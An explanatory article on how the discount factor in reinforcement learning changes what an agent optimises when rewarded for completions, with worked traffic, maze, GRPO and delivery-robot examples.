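# How the discount factor changes what a reinforcement-learning agent optimises when it is rewarded for completions

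## What does the discount factor do in a task that ends?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a numerical reward, and its designer wants it to collect as much reward as possible over time. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. Textbooks introduce the discount factor mainly for tasks that go on forever, where a plain sum of rewards could grow without limit.

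Many tasks end, such as a one-hour traffic simulation or a delivery robot's shift. The sum of undiscounted rewards is then finite, so the usual reason for discounting does not apply, but a discount factor below one still affects which behaviour earns the highest score. This effect is easiest to see when the agent is rewarded for completions, such as trips, deliveries or solved problems.

### The parts of the problem

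In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide time into discrete steps. At each step the agent observes the state, a description of its situation, and selects an action. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent selects actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to each action available in each state. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Researchers call this requirement the Markov property, and a problem that meets it a Markov decision process.

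An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The horizon, H, is the largest number of steps an episode can last. With steps counted from 1 and R_t standing for the reward at step t, the return of an episode is the weighted sum

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} R_H = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} R_t$$

If the episode ends before H, the remaining rewards count as zero. At γ = 0.99, a unit of reward has weight 1 at step 1, 0.99 at step 2, about 0.90 at step 11 and about 0.37 at step 101. At γ = 1 every step has the same weight, and at γ = 0 only the first reward counts. Authors differ slightly in where they start counting. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a goal reached in 15 steps the weight γ^15, where the formula above gives γ^14. The difference multiplies every return by the same constant, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

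The environment and the policy usually both involve chance, so one policy can produce different returns in different episodes. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

An agent receives a completion reward at the step where it completes a trip, task or goal. In two of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot arm earns +1 for each object it picks up and places, and an office robot earns +1 for each empty can it collects. The reward below is one unit per completion unless stated otherwise.

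### How an episode stops

A fixed-length episode runs for H steps whatever the agent does, as when a traffic-signal controller faces exactly one simulated hour of traffic. In early termination, the task ends before H because the agent has succeeded or failed, as when it finds the way out of a maze or a walking robot falls over. In truncation, an experimenter stops the run after some number of steps for practical reasons, such as giving the agent a fresh starting point, although the task would otherwise have continued.

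A fixed-length task and a truncated one can be hard to tell apart, because both stop when time runs out. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, which explains a design change in a common software library for such experiments, distinguishes them by whether the time limit is part of the task. If it is, the task ends at the limit and nothing after it has any value. Otherwise, the agent's objective still includes the rewards that could have followed the last state.

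*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on whether the time limit is part of the task. One of its test tasks was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the researchers made the limit part of the task and gave the agent the remaining time as an input, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward and fall as time ran out, which gained a little extra distance. That is the right behaviour in a race over a fixed period, but a failure for a robot that should keep going. The researchers also trained an agent for the open-ended version. Whenever the time limit cut off an episode, they credited this agent with an estimate of the reward that would have followed. After training on episodes of only 200 steps, it could hop for at least a million. Both agents learned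 successfully, but their objectives differed even though the robot and the reward for moving were the same.

A genuine time limit also means that the state has to include the time left. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the last seconds of the game. The best action in a finite-horizon task generally depends on the number of steps left, so two situations that differ only in that number are different states. Pardo and colleagues therefore argue that the agent should receive the remaining time as part of its input.

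### Three readings of the discount factor

The most literal reading of γ is as a preference about time. Dewanto and Gallagher connect it with economics, where (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate, about 1 percent per step at γ = 0.99. On this reading, a designer who sets γ = 0.99 for a delivery robot is claiming that a delivery one step from now is worth 0.99 of a delivery now. The designer can check γ by comparing that trade-off with what they want from the task.

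γ can also stand for the chance that the process survives. Suppose that after every step the process has a probability of 1−γ of stopping for good, whatever the agent does. A reward at step t then arrives only if the process has come through the t−1 earlier opportunities to stop, and the probability of that is γ^(t−1). An agent that simply adds up its rewards, with no preference about timing, can therefore expect R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 and so on, which is the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher mention a person switching off a robot and an engine failing in bad weather as endings of this type. They also point out the limit of the equivalence. A single constant describes the risk accurately only if the risk is the same in every state and under every action. A driver who can raise the probability of a crash by speeding does not face a constant risk, and γ alone cannot represent that.

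On the last reading, γ is a technical device. In a task that never ends, an agent that receives +1 at every step and one that receives +2 both have infinite totals, so we cannot rank them by the plain sum. With γ below one, the first total becomes 1/(1−γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, and the second becomes twice that. Discounting also makes some learning algorithms more stable, a benefit unrelated to what the designer wants the agent to do. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when it is used only for technical reasons like these.

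A task with a finite horizon doesn't need discounting to keep the total reward finite. If no single reward exceeds r, then H rewards add up to at most H times r, even at γ = 1. Sutton and Barto's notation allows an infinite horizon or γ = 1, but not both. Murphy likewise regards γ = 1 as acceptable when the episode length is fixed and known. The total can still be infinite if the task can end but doesn't have to. Sutton and Barto describe a cart that balances a pole and earns +1 for every step until the pole falls, which ends the episode. A perfect controller never lets the pole fall, so its undiscounted return is infinite. A cap on the number of steps guarantees a finite total in a task like this.

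People often keep γ below one even when they don't need to. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes this habit, and Pardo and colleagues explain it as a way to give short-term rewards more priority, which is the time preference again. In a fixed-length episode, nothing stops the process at random and the sum of rewards is already finite, so a γ of 0.99 can only be a preference for earlier rewards or an aid to training. The formula for the return is the same in both cases, so the return favours faster completions even if the designer picked 0.99 because it was a software package's default.

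Formal definitions do little to show whether the designer meant γ to be part of the objective or merely found it convenient. *Reward Machines* (2020), for example, follows a common convention and lists γ as one component of the decision problem, alongside the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities.

### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

The agent's planning range is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. This quantity is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, and if γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, it is also the average number of steps before the process stops. The range in real time depends on how long a step is. In Murphy's example, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a range of 2 seconds.

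The planning range is only approximate, because rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63 percent of the total weight and all later steps carry the other 37. Dewanto and Gallagher give a stricter measure, showing that the rewards after step τ can add at most γ^τ·r/(1−γ) to the return, where r is the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, τ has to be 459 steps, more than four times the planning range, before that remainder falls to 1 percent of the largest possible total.

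In a task that ends, the effect of the discount factor γ depends on its range relative to the episode length H. If H is 60 and γ is 0.9, the range is a sixth of the episode, and rewards near the end have very little weight. If γ is 0.999, the range is far longer than the episode, and rewards have nearly equal weight throughout. The same γ can therefore greatly reduce the weight of late rewards in a long episode but have almost no effect in a short one.

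### Ten trips in sixty steps

A small example will serve for the calculations in later sections. An agent controls traffic on a network where ten trips are under way from the first step. The episode has a fixed length of 60 steps, and the agent receives one unit of reward at the step where a trip is completed and nothing otherwise. Two policies are available:

- Policy A completes one trip at each of steps 1 to 10.
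- Policy B completes all ten trips at step 60.

Both policies finish everything by the horizon, but most people would say that A is better. Whether A also has the higher return depends on γ. At γ = 1, the two policies have the same return, for reasons given in the next section.

Policy A's return would be the same if the episode ended as soon as the tenth trip was complete, rather than after a fixed number of steps. The policy would stop at step 10 and skip the remaining fifty steps, which contain no reward. The return would change if the designer also penalised each step until the end of the episode.

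### Four settings, one objective

The Last Moment problem, a toy problem from Pardo and colleagues, is small enough to show how the settings interact. The agent starts in state A. At each step it can stay there for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of -1. The episode has a fixed length, so the best plan without discounting is to stay in A and jump at the last step.

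The table starts with a three-step version of the game with γ = 0.9 and changes one setting at a time. The variations and returns come from simple arithmetic on the original game.

| Version | Jump at step 1 | Jump at step 2 | Jump at step 3 | Never jump | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, γ = 0.9 | −0.71 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0 | Jump at step 3 |
| Discount factor 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 | Jump at step 1 |
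| Trap costs 0.1 per step | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0 | Jump at step 1 |
| No time limit | −8.00 | −7.20 | −6.48 | 0 | Never jump |
| Jump ends the episode | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0 | Jump at step 1 |

Between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.4, the optimal policy changes at exactly γ = 0.5. Jumping now instead of one step later earns 1, loses γ in the trap at the next step, and forgoes the γ that jumping at the next step would have earned. All later rewards are the same either way, so the difference is 1−2γ, however many steps remain. Such sharp switches are normal. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 1966 result by Smallwood that, in a finite decision process without a time limit, the possible discount factors divide into a finite number of intervals, with some policy optimal throughout each one.

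Sutton and Barto sensibly advise designers to use the reward to convey what they want achieved, but the reward is only part of the objective, which also includes the discount factor, the horizon and the stopping rule. Changing any one of them can change which policy is best. In three of the four altered versions, the rewards for jumping and for sitting in the trap are the same as in the original, but the best policy is different. In the traffic example, if the horizon were 59 steps instead of 60, policy A would still have ten completions but policy B would have none.

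## Why does a completion reward without discounting leave the agent indifferent to time?

At γ = 1, the return from completion rewards is the number of tasks the agent completes by the horizon, regardless of when it completes them.

### The completion times cancel

Let N_t stand for the number of trips completed by the end of step t, with N_0 = 0. Each completion earns one unit, so the reward at step t is the increase in the count during that step, R_t = N_t − N_{t−1}. Without discounting, the return is

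$$G = (N_1 - N_0) + (N_2 - N_1) + \dots + (N_H - N_{H-1}) = N_H - N_0 = N_H$$

Every count between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these counts cancel, as in any telescoping sum. Only the final count remains, so any two episodes with the same final count have the same return. With γ below one, the two appearances of each count have different weights and no longer cancel, so discounting can give those episodes different returns.

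When outcomes are random and γ = 1, the agent maximises the expected value of N_H, which is the sum over all trips of the probability that the trip is complete by step H. Two policies therefore tie whenever they complete the same expected number of trips by the horizon, whatever their speed. Tied policies can also differ in reliability. A policy that always completes nine trips out of ten ties with one that completes all ten in 90 percent of episodes and none in the rest.

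In the traffic example, the tenth trip finishes at step 10 under policy A and at step 60 under policy B. Both policies have a return of 10, even though A's trips take 55 steps in total and B's take 600. If each trip could finish at any of the 60 steps, all 60^10 possible schedules (about 6 × 10^17) would have a return of 10.

The tie remains even if the reward differs between trips. A designer could give a reward of 20 for a full bus and 1 for a car, and the total would still not depend on when each trip was completed, provided that the reward for a given vehicle stayed the same throughout the episode.

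A task with a single goal works the same way, except that the final count can only be 0 or 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each step is a token (a word or part of a word). The reward is 1 if the response contains a correct answer when the model ends it, and 0 otherwise. The undiscounted return is therefore the probability of a correct answer within the token limit.

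Ayoub and colleagues construct a small problem with two policies that always reach the goal but differ in how often they take the longer of two routes. If one takes it with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9, they need 3.1 and 3.9 steps on average, but both have an undiscounted return of 1. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about navigation, where, without discounting, an agent that receives +1 for reaching its destination has no incentive to get there sooner.

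### The maze exercise

Sutton and Barto's textbook includes an exercise on this problem. A designer wants a robot to run a maze and gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times. Each run is an episode, and the robot's objective is to maximise the undiscounted total reward. After some training, the robot is no better at escaping. Sutton and Barto ask what is going wrong and whether the designer has effectively communicated the goal to the agent.

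Without discounting, a robot that escapes in 20 steps and one that escapes in 20,000 both have a return of 1. The designer presumably wanted a fast escape, but the objective doesn't reward speed.

The exercise doesn't mention a time limit, so the robot may have been optimal before training began. Suppose it starts by moving at random in a finite maze and can reach the exit from every position. It will then eventually escape with probability 1, so its expected return is already 1, the highest possible, and training can't raise it. Elsewhere in the book, Sutton and Barto note that designers of maze tasks often use a reward of −1 for every step before the escape, which makes quicker escapes score higher.

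The same lack of progress could instead occur because the reward is too rare to learn from. Suppose the experimenter stops every run after 1,000 steps, and the maze is so large that a robot moving at random escapes in only one run out of 500. The first hundred runs then have an 82 percent chance of all returning 0, and a robot that has never escaped has no evidence about which moves lead to the exit. Discounting doesn't help, because a reward of zero is still zero after discounting.

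The designer can tell the two problems apart by looking at the returns. If nearly all of them are 1 and the escapes aren't getting faster, the objective doesn't reward speed, and the designer has to change it. If nearly all of them are 0, the robot needs easier starting positions, more frequent feedback or a better way of exploring. The exercise as written fits the first problem better, because only an escape ends an episode, so every finished run has earned its +1.

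### What equal returns do to training

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms use the advantage, the amount by which a return exceeds the policy's average return. They make actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. If every sampled episode in the traffic example completes all ten trips, every return is 10, the average is 10 and every advantage is 0. The algorithm then treats an episode that finished at step 10 the same as one that finished at step 60.

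Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models to reason, calculates the advantage directly from a group of responses that the model writes to the same question. An automatic checker gives each response a reward, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

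Suppose that six responses out of eight are correct. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A correct response has the same advantage whether it is 300 tokens long or 3,000. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how strongly GRPO learns from each group. If k responses out of G are correct, the update is the average difference between the correct and incorrect responses' learning directions, multiplied by

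$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

This multiplier is largest when half the responses in a group are correct. The update is zero when all of them are correct or all are wrong, and Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G responses is silent with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, but 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 92 percent at p = 0.99. The signal therefore disappears as the model's accuracy on a question approaches 100 percent, even if its answers are still much longer than necessary.

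Silent groups are common. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be silent, including those in which every response is wrong. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that more than 35 percent of the questions in their training runs with two sizes of model had no correct response. Those questions resemble the maze whose exit the robot never finds. GRPO's update is zero whether every response in a group is right or every response is wrong, but the raw rewards show which case it is.

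Researchers have looked for ways to avoid wasting computation on silent groups, but the two methods below don't create a preference for speed. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of questions with only correct responses kept rising during training. Its training system discards groups that are all correct or all wrong and samples more questions to replace them. The model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 when this technique was added to the system's other changes, which is good evidence that the replacement questions were more useful for accuracy. However, the model can't learn to solve a question faster from responses that the system discards because they were all correct.

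Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the average so that it never reaches 0 or 1. When all eight responses are correct, they use 0.9 rather than 1. Each response then has the same small positive advantage, so long responses get as much credit as short ones.

A model can still change when all the advantages are zero. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which still applies when the rewards are identical. Training on other questions also changes the parameters the model uses for questions it has already solved. Its responses to those solved questions may therefore become shorter or longer, even though neither change earns a higher return.

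### Wandering and looping

Other algorithms learn the optimal value of each action, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then behaves optimally. In the maze without a time limit, the robot can still reach the exit after any move, so every move has an optimal value of 1, including a step in the wrong direction. A greedy policy always selects an action with the highest value, so here it has to choose among tied actions. If its tie-breaking rule sends the robot left at one junction and right at the next, the robot can go back and forth forever and earn nothing.

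The learned values can also be wrong in a way that further learning doesn't correct. *Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (2026) gives an example in which the agent can either stay where it is or take a gamble. The gamble reaches the target with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends in failure, so its value is 1/2. Staying leads back to the same state, where the same two actions are available, so a standard learning algorithm calculates the value of staying, x, from the equation

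$$x = \max(x, \tfrac{1}{2})$$

Any x of at least 1/2 satisfies this equation. If the algorithm starts with an estimate of 0.8 for staying, it may never revise it, and the greedy policy will stay put forever, even though the true value of staying forever is 0. With a discount factor below one, the only solution is x = γ/2, which is less than the value of the gamble, so the greedy policy takes the gamble.

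Some methods prevent endless loops without discounting. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a procedure that merges a set of states into one if the agent can circulate among them indefinitely. The merged problem has a unique solution, which can be used to recover the values of the original states. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) uses a modified calculation that escapes such loops and, whatever the initial estimates, finds the correct probabilities of reaching the goal. These methods solve the problem of never arriving, but they don't make the agent arrive sooner, because a policy that reaches the exit in 1,000 steps still has the same value as one that takes 10.

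A deadline also rules out endless wandering, as long as the agent can observe the time left. Suppose the robot is 10 steps from the exit, has 60 steps left and always moves as intended. It can waste 50 steps and still escape, so the optimal value of its position is 1 while at least 10 steps remain and 0 after that. A robot with correct values may wander until 10 steps remain, but it must then take the shortest route.

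Going straight to the exit is also optimal for an undiscounted agent, so it has no incentive to delay. It may learn the direct route because of its initial policy or the order in which it explores. But the objective doesn't favour arriving early, and a different training run might produce a slower agent with the same return.

### How a deadline can still reward haste

The two policies tie only if the slower one completes as many tasks as the faster one. If delay makes the agent more likely to miss the deadline, the slower policy has a lower expected return even at γ = 1.

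Suppose that an agent needs one success, has H attempts left and succeeds at each attempt with probability q, independently of the others. It fails overall only if every attempt fails, so its probability of success is 1 − (1−q)^H. If it wastes one attempt, the probability is 1 − (1−q)^(H−1). The loss is therefore

$$(1-q)^{H-1} - (1-q)^H = q(1-q)^{H-1}$$

The wasted attempt matters only if it would have succeeded and all the others fail. The formula gives the probability of this, and the table shows how the loss depends on the number of attempts left.

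| Attempts left | Loss at q = 0.1 | Loss at q = 0.5 | Loss at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 0.125 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.001 | Less than one in a billion |
| 20 | 0.014 | About one in a million | Effectively zero |

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.5, wasting one of three attempts lowers the expected return by 0.125, which is a strong incentive to hurry. With 20 attempts left, wasting one lowers it by only about a millionth, and wasting 10 lowers it by only about 0.001. The incentive persists over more attempts when the task is difficult. At q = 0.1, wasting one of 20 attempts still lowers the expected return by more than 0.01.

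A loss of one in a million breaks the tie mathematically, but a learning algorithm is unlikely to detect it. With 20 attempts at q = 0.5, the agent fails in about one episode in a million, or about two in a million if it wastes an attempt. A training run of 10,000 episodes will usually contain no failures in either case, so all the returns will be equal and the advantages zero. With only three attempts, wasting one lowers the success rate from 87.5 to 75 percent, and a few hundred episodes are enough to show the difference.

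A small chance of delay also breaks the tie between policies A and B, because B has no steps to spare. If a one-step delay makes all of B's trips miss the deadline in 1 percent of episodes, B's expected return falls to 9.9, while A's remains 10. But a policy that finishes all ten trips at step 30 is also safe from short delays, so it still ties with A. The risk of missing the deadline gives the agent a reason to leave a safety margin, but not to finish earlier than that margin requires.

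The agent also has a reason to hurry if finishing one task lets it start another. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot earns +1 per can, so in a shift of fixed length it earns more by working faster, as long as there are always more cans to find. The traffic example has only ten trips, so an agent that completes them all can't increase the count by going faster.

### When indifference is what the designer wants

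Sometimes the designer doesn't mind when the agent finishes, as long as it meets the deadline. A company that needs its accounts by 8 a.m. may gain nothing from having them at 2 a.m. An undiscounted completion reward matches that aim. A preference for speed would be a mistake if it led the agent to accept a higher risk of not finishing.

Games often reward the result regardless of how long it takes. Sutton and Barto regard +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw as the natural rewards in chess, and under this scoring a win in 30 moves is worth the same as a win in 130. A designer who prefers shorter wins can handle that separately. Haque et al. (2021) describe how the developers of Lc0, a chess program trained through self-play, added an output that predicts how many moves remain. A program could use such a prediction to choose between two winning moves without changing what a win is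 worth.

Some problems are only about whether the agent can reach a goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* discusses one called MAXPROB, in which a planner ignores the cost of actions and maximises only the probability of reaching the goal. One use is to identify dead ends, the states from which the agent can never reach the goal, and a preference for short routes is irrelevant to that. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) studies a related problem in which a process has to reach a target before it dies out. A late arrival counts as much as an early one, so delay matters only if it increases the risk of extinction.

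Whether a language model's indifference to time matters depends on how people will use the model. Someone who wants a proof of a difficult theorem by the end of the week may not care whether the model takes an hour or a day. A company that answers millions of routine questions does care, because longer reasoning uses more computation and memory and makes the service slower, as Ayoub and colleagues point out. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no discounting, both would train the model on the same objective.

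## How does a discount factor below one reward finishing early?

With a discount factor below one, a completion reward is worth less the later it arrives. Let T_i stand for the completion time of trip i. The trip's single unit of reward has weight γ^(T_i − 1), so the return is a sum over the trips that the agent completes by the horizon:

$$G = \sum_{i\ \text{completed}} \gamma^{\,T_i-1}$$

In the traffic example, policy A completes one trip at each of steps 1 to 10. At γ = 0.99 its return is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^9, or about 9.56. Policy B completes all ten trips at step 60, so its return is 10 × 0.99^59, or about 5.53. The two policies tie at γ = 1, but A has the higher return at any discount factor below one, because each of its trips finishes before any of B's.

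### What one step of delay costs

Delaying a single trip from step t to step t+1 multiplies its contribution to the return by γ, so the return falls by (1−γ)γ^(t−1). At γ = 0.99, the loss is 0.0100 for a trip due at step 1 and 0.0056 for one due at step 59, which is 1 percent of the trip's discounted value in both cases. Zhao describes each wasted step as a penalty, and this penalty gives the navigating agent from the previous section a reason to take the direct route.

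A wasted step often delays several rewards at once. *ProCredit* (2026), which studies language models that work on a task over many turns, gives a general formula for the loss. If the agent inserts one extra turn that changes nothing except the timing, every later reward arrives one turn later, and the return falls by (1−γ) times the discounted value of the rewards still to come. The paper calls this loss a length tax. For each extra turn, it is 5 percent of that discounted value at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1.

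The same formula applies to policy A. If the agent wastes a step before the first trip finishes, all ten rewards arrive one step later and the return falls by 0.096. If it wastes a step after the fifth trip, only five rewards are delayed and the return falls by 0.047. A wasted step after the tenth trip does not change the return, because no rewards remain.

An extra turn reduces the discounted reward for finishing by the same proportion whether or not the turn is useful. At γ = 0.95 the reduction is 5 percent, so a model should use a turn to check its answer only if the check raises its chance of success enough to make up for that. If the chance is 80 percent without the check, it has to be above 84.2 percent with it. Discounting can therefore shorten a language model's work. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as one of the two main ways to get shorter responses,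 along with a negative reward for each step.

### The final count and the bonus for speed

Each term in the sum over trips is the contribution of one completion. Rearranging the sum separates how many trips the agent completes from how early it completes them.

The reward at step t is again N_t − N_{t−1}, where N_t is the number of trips completed by the end of step t, so each count appears twice in the return. It appears once with a plus sign and weight γ^(t−1), and once with a minus sign and weight γ^t, because the next step's reward subtracts it. Without discounting the two cancel. With discounting they leave a remainder of γ^(t−1) − γ^t, which equals (1−γ)γ^(t−1). The final count N_H appears only once, because no later reward subtracts it. The return is therefore

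$$G = \gamma^{H-1}N_H + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{H-1}\gamma^{t-1}N_t$$

This rearrangement is called summation by parts. It is exact for any γ and any pattern of completions.

The first term depends only on how many trips the agent has completed by the horizon, and it weights each one as if it had finished at the last possible step. The second term is a bonus for completing trips earlier. A trip that finishes at step 10 is counted at step 10 and every later step, earning a little each time, while a trip that finishes at step 60 is counted only in the final total.

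At γ = 0.99, both policies in the traffic example get 5.53 from the first term. Policy B gets no bonus because its count is zero until the last step. Policy A gets a bonus of 4.03, close to the maximum of 4.47, which an agent could earn only by completing all ten trips at step 1. At γ = 1, the bonus is zero.

The weights in the formula are positive and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. This lets us apply the earlier reading of γ, as a chance of survival, to the deadline. If the deadline is random, falling at each step t before H with probability (1−γ)γ^(t−1) and otherwise at H, the discounted return is the expected number of trips the agent has completed by the deadline. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) works with the same kind of random deadline, known as a geometric stopping time.

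At γ = 0.99, the random deadline has a 55 percent chance of falling at step 60 or later, and policy B completes nothing if it falls earlier. Policy A has a 91 percent chance of finishing all ten trips by the deadline. A discounted agent has the same objective as one whose deadline could come at any step, so it always gains by finishing sooner.

### Discount factors close to one

When γ is close to one, the bonus for speed is small, and a simple approximation shows what it measures. A completion at step T has weight γ^(T−1), which is roughly 1 − (1−γ)(T−1). Let S be the sum of the completion times of all the trips that the agent completes. Adding up the weights gives

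$$G \approx N_H - (1-\gamma)(S - N_H)$$

The approximate return gives the number of completions a weight of about one and subtracts the sum of completion times, S, with a smaller weight of 1−γ. In the traffic example, S is 55 for policy A and 600 for policy B. The table compares the approximation with the exact return.

| γ | A, exact | A, approximate | B, exact | B, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
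| 0.999 | 9.955 | 9.955 | 9.427 | 9.410 |
| 0.99 | 9.562 | 9.550 | 5.527 | 4.100 |
| 0.9 | 6.513 | 5.500 | 0.020 | −49.000 |

The approximation works when (1−γ)H is much smaller than 1. In a 60-step episode, this product is 0.06 at γ = 0.999, and the exact and approximate returns for B differ by less than 0.02. At γ = 0.9 the product is 6, and the approximate return for B is negative, although the true return cannot be negative when every reward is zero or positive. With stronger discounting, the return also depends on how the delay is spread over the trips, so the sum of completion times no longer describes it well.

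The approximation shows why a γ just below one is an appealing way to remove the degeneracy at γ = 1. If two policies have different expected numbers of completions, that difference stays the same as γ approaches one, while the time term shrinks towards zero. The policy with more expected completions therefore has the higher return once γ is close enough to one. If the expected numbers are equal, only the time term separates the policies, and the one with the smaller expected sum of completion times has the higher return.

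Comparing completion times makes sense only between policies that complete the same number of trips. S leaves out trips that the agent never completes, so an agent could reduce S to zero by completing nothing. It has no incentive to do that, because each completion adds a positive amount to the exact return, even at the last step.

How close γ must be to one to keep the agent from abandoning slow trips depends partly on the number of trips. Suppose γ is 0.999, and abandoning one trip that would finish at step 60 lets every other trip finish at step 10 instead of step 11. Abandoning the slow trip loses 0.943 of return and gains 0.00099 for each other trip. With nine other trips, the total gain is about 0.009, so the agent should keep the slow trip. With 1,000 other trips, the total gain is 0.991, so abandoning it raises the return.

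The agent values one extra completion about as much as saving a total of 1/(1−γ) steps across all other trips. At γ = 0.999, that is 1,000 steps. Ten trips can't save that many steps in a 60-step episode, but 1,000 trips can do so by each finishing one step earlier. A designer who wants the number of completions to come first therefore needs to recheck the discount factor when moving from a small test network to a whole city.

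### Rewards that arrive on a fixed date

Discounting depends on when the reward arrives, which isn't always when the agent finishes the task. Suppose the designer of the traffic controller counts the completed trips at the end of the hour and gives the reward for all of them at step 60. Policies A and B then both have a return of 5.53 at γ = 0.99, and they tie at every other discount factor too. The bonus term in the summation-by-parts formula is zero because no reward arrives before the last step.

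Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, prove this for tasks that an agent either achieves or fails. Their agents have goals such as reaching a target before the episode ends while avoiding collisions throughout. A monitoring program follows each episode and gives a reward of 1 at the end if the agent has met its goal, and 0 otherwise. If every episode has the same length and the reward comes at the last step, the expected return with steps counted from 1 is

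$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \gamma^{H-1}\Pr(\text{success})$$

The factor γ^(H−1) is the same for every policy. Multiplying all returns by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so any policy that maximises the discounted return also maximises the probability of success. No discount factor between zero and one creates a preference for speed here.

The result also holds for several agents with different goals. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Discounting multiplies the gain from any such change by the same factor, so the equilibria stay the same.

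Discounting still changes the size of the return, which can matter in practice. Adalat and colleagues treat improvements of less than 0.05 in an agent's success probability as negligible, and one of their test games lasts up to 256 steps. If the reward always came at step 256, a 0.05 improvement in success probability would raise the discounted return by only about 0.004 at γ = 0.99. Anyone who applied the 0.05 threshold directly to discounted returns would dismiss large improvements. In a 1,000-step episode, the same discount factor multiplies a reward at the end by about 0.00004, so the learning algorithm has to work with very small numbers even though the best policy is unchanged.

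If the episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds or fails, the reward arrives at the final step, T, which differs between policies. Adalat and colleagues show that the return is then γ^T if the agent succeeds (or γ^(T−1) if steps are counted from 1) and 0 if it fails. The expected return therefore depends on both the probability and the time of success. It can't exceed the success probability, and if steps are counted from 1, it can't fall below γ^(H−1) times that probability, where H is the maximum number of steps.

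For example, a delivery robot might have one parcel and 60 steps to deliver it. On the quick route, it delivers the parcel at step 10 with probability 0.90, and otherwise drops it. On the careful route, it delivers the parcel at step 50 with probability 0.95. The discount factor is 0.99.

| Route | Probability of success | Return if the reward comes at step 60 | Return if success ends the episode |
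|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.90 | 0.497 | 0.822 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.525 | 0.581 |

The careful route is better when the reward comes at step 60, as it would be without discounting, but the quick route is better when success ends the episode, even though it fails twice as often. If both routes had a success probability of 0.95, they would tie at 0.525 with the reward at step 60, and the quick route would lead by 0.868 to 0.581 if success ended the episode.

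The second rule stops the episode early and also brings the reward forward. Only the reward's timing affects these returns, since idle steps after the delivery would carry no reward. Whether discounting favours speed therefore depends on when the program issues the reward. In a fixed-length episode, it can do so either at delivery or at the end.

Some goals can't be achieved early. In one of the games from Adalat and colleagues, a guard tries to keep an intruder from reaching a certain place. The intruder succeeds when it arrives, so if the episode ends then, discounting favours arriving early. The guard succeeds only if time runs out before the intruder arrives. Its success reward always comes at the time limit, so discounting gives it no reason to change its strategy.

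### Penalties are worth postponing

Discounting shrinks a late penalty just as it shrinks a late reward, so an agent that can't avoid a penalty can still raise its return by delaying it. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 lowers the return by 0.91 at step 10 but by only 0.55 at step 60.

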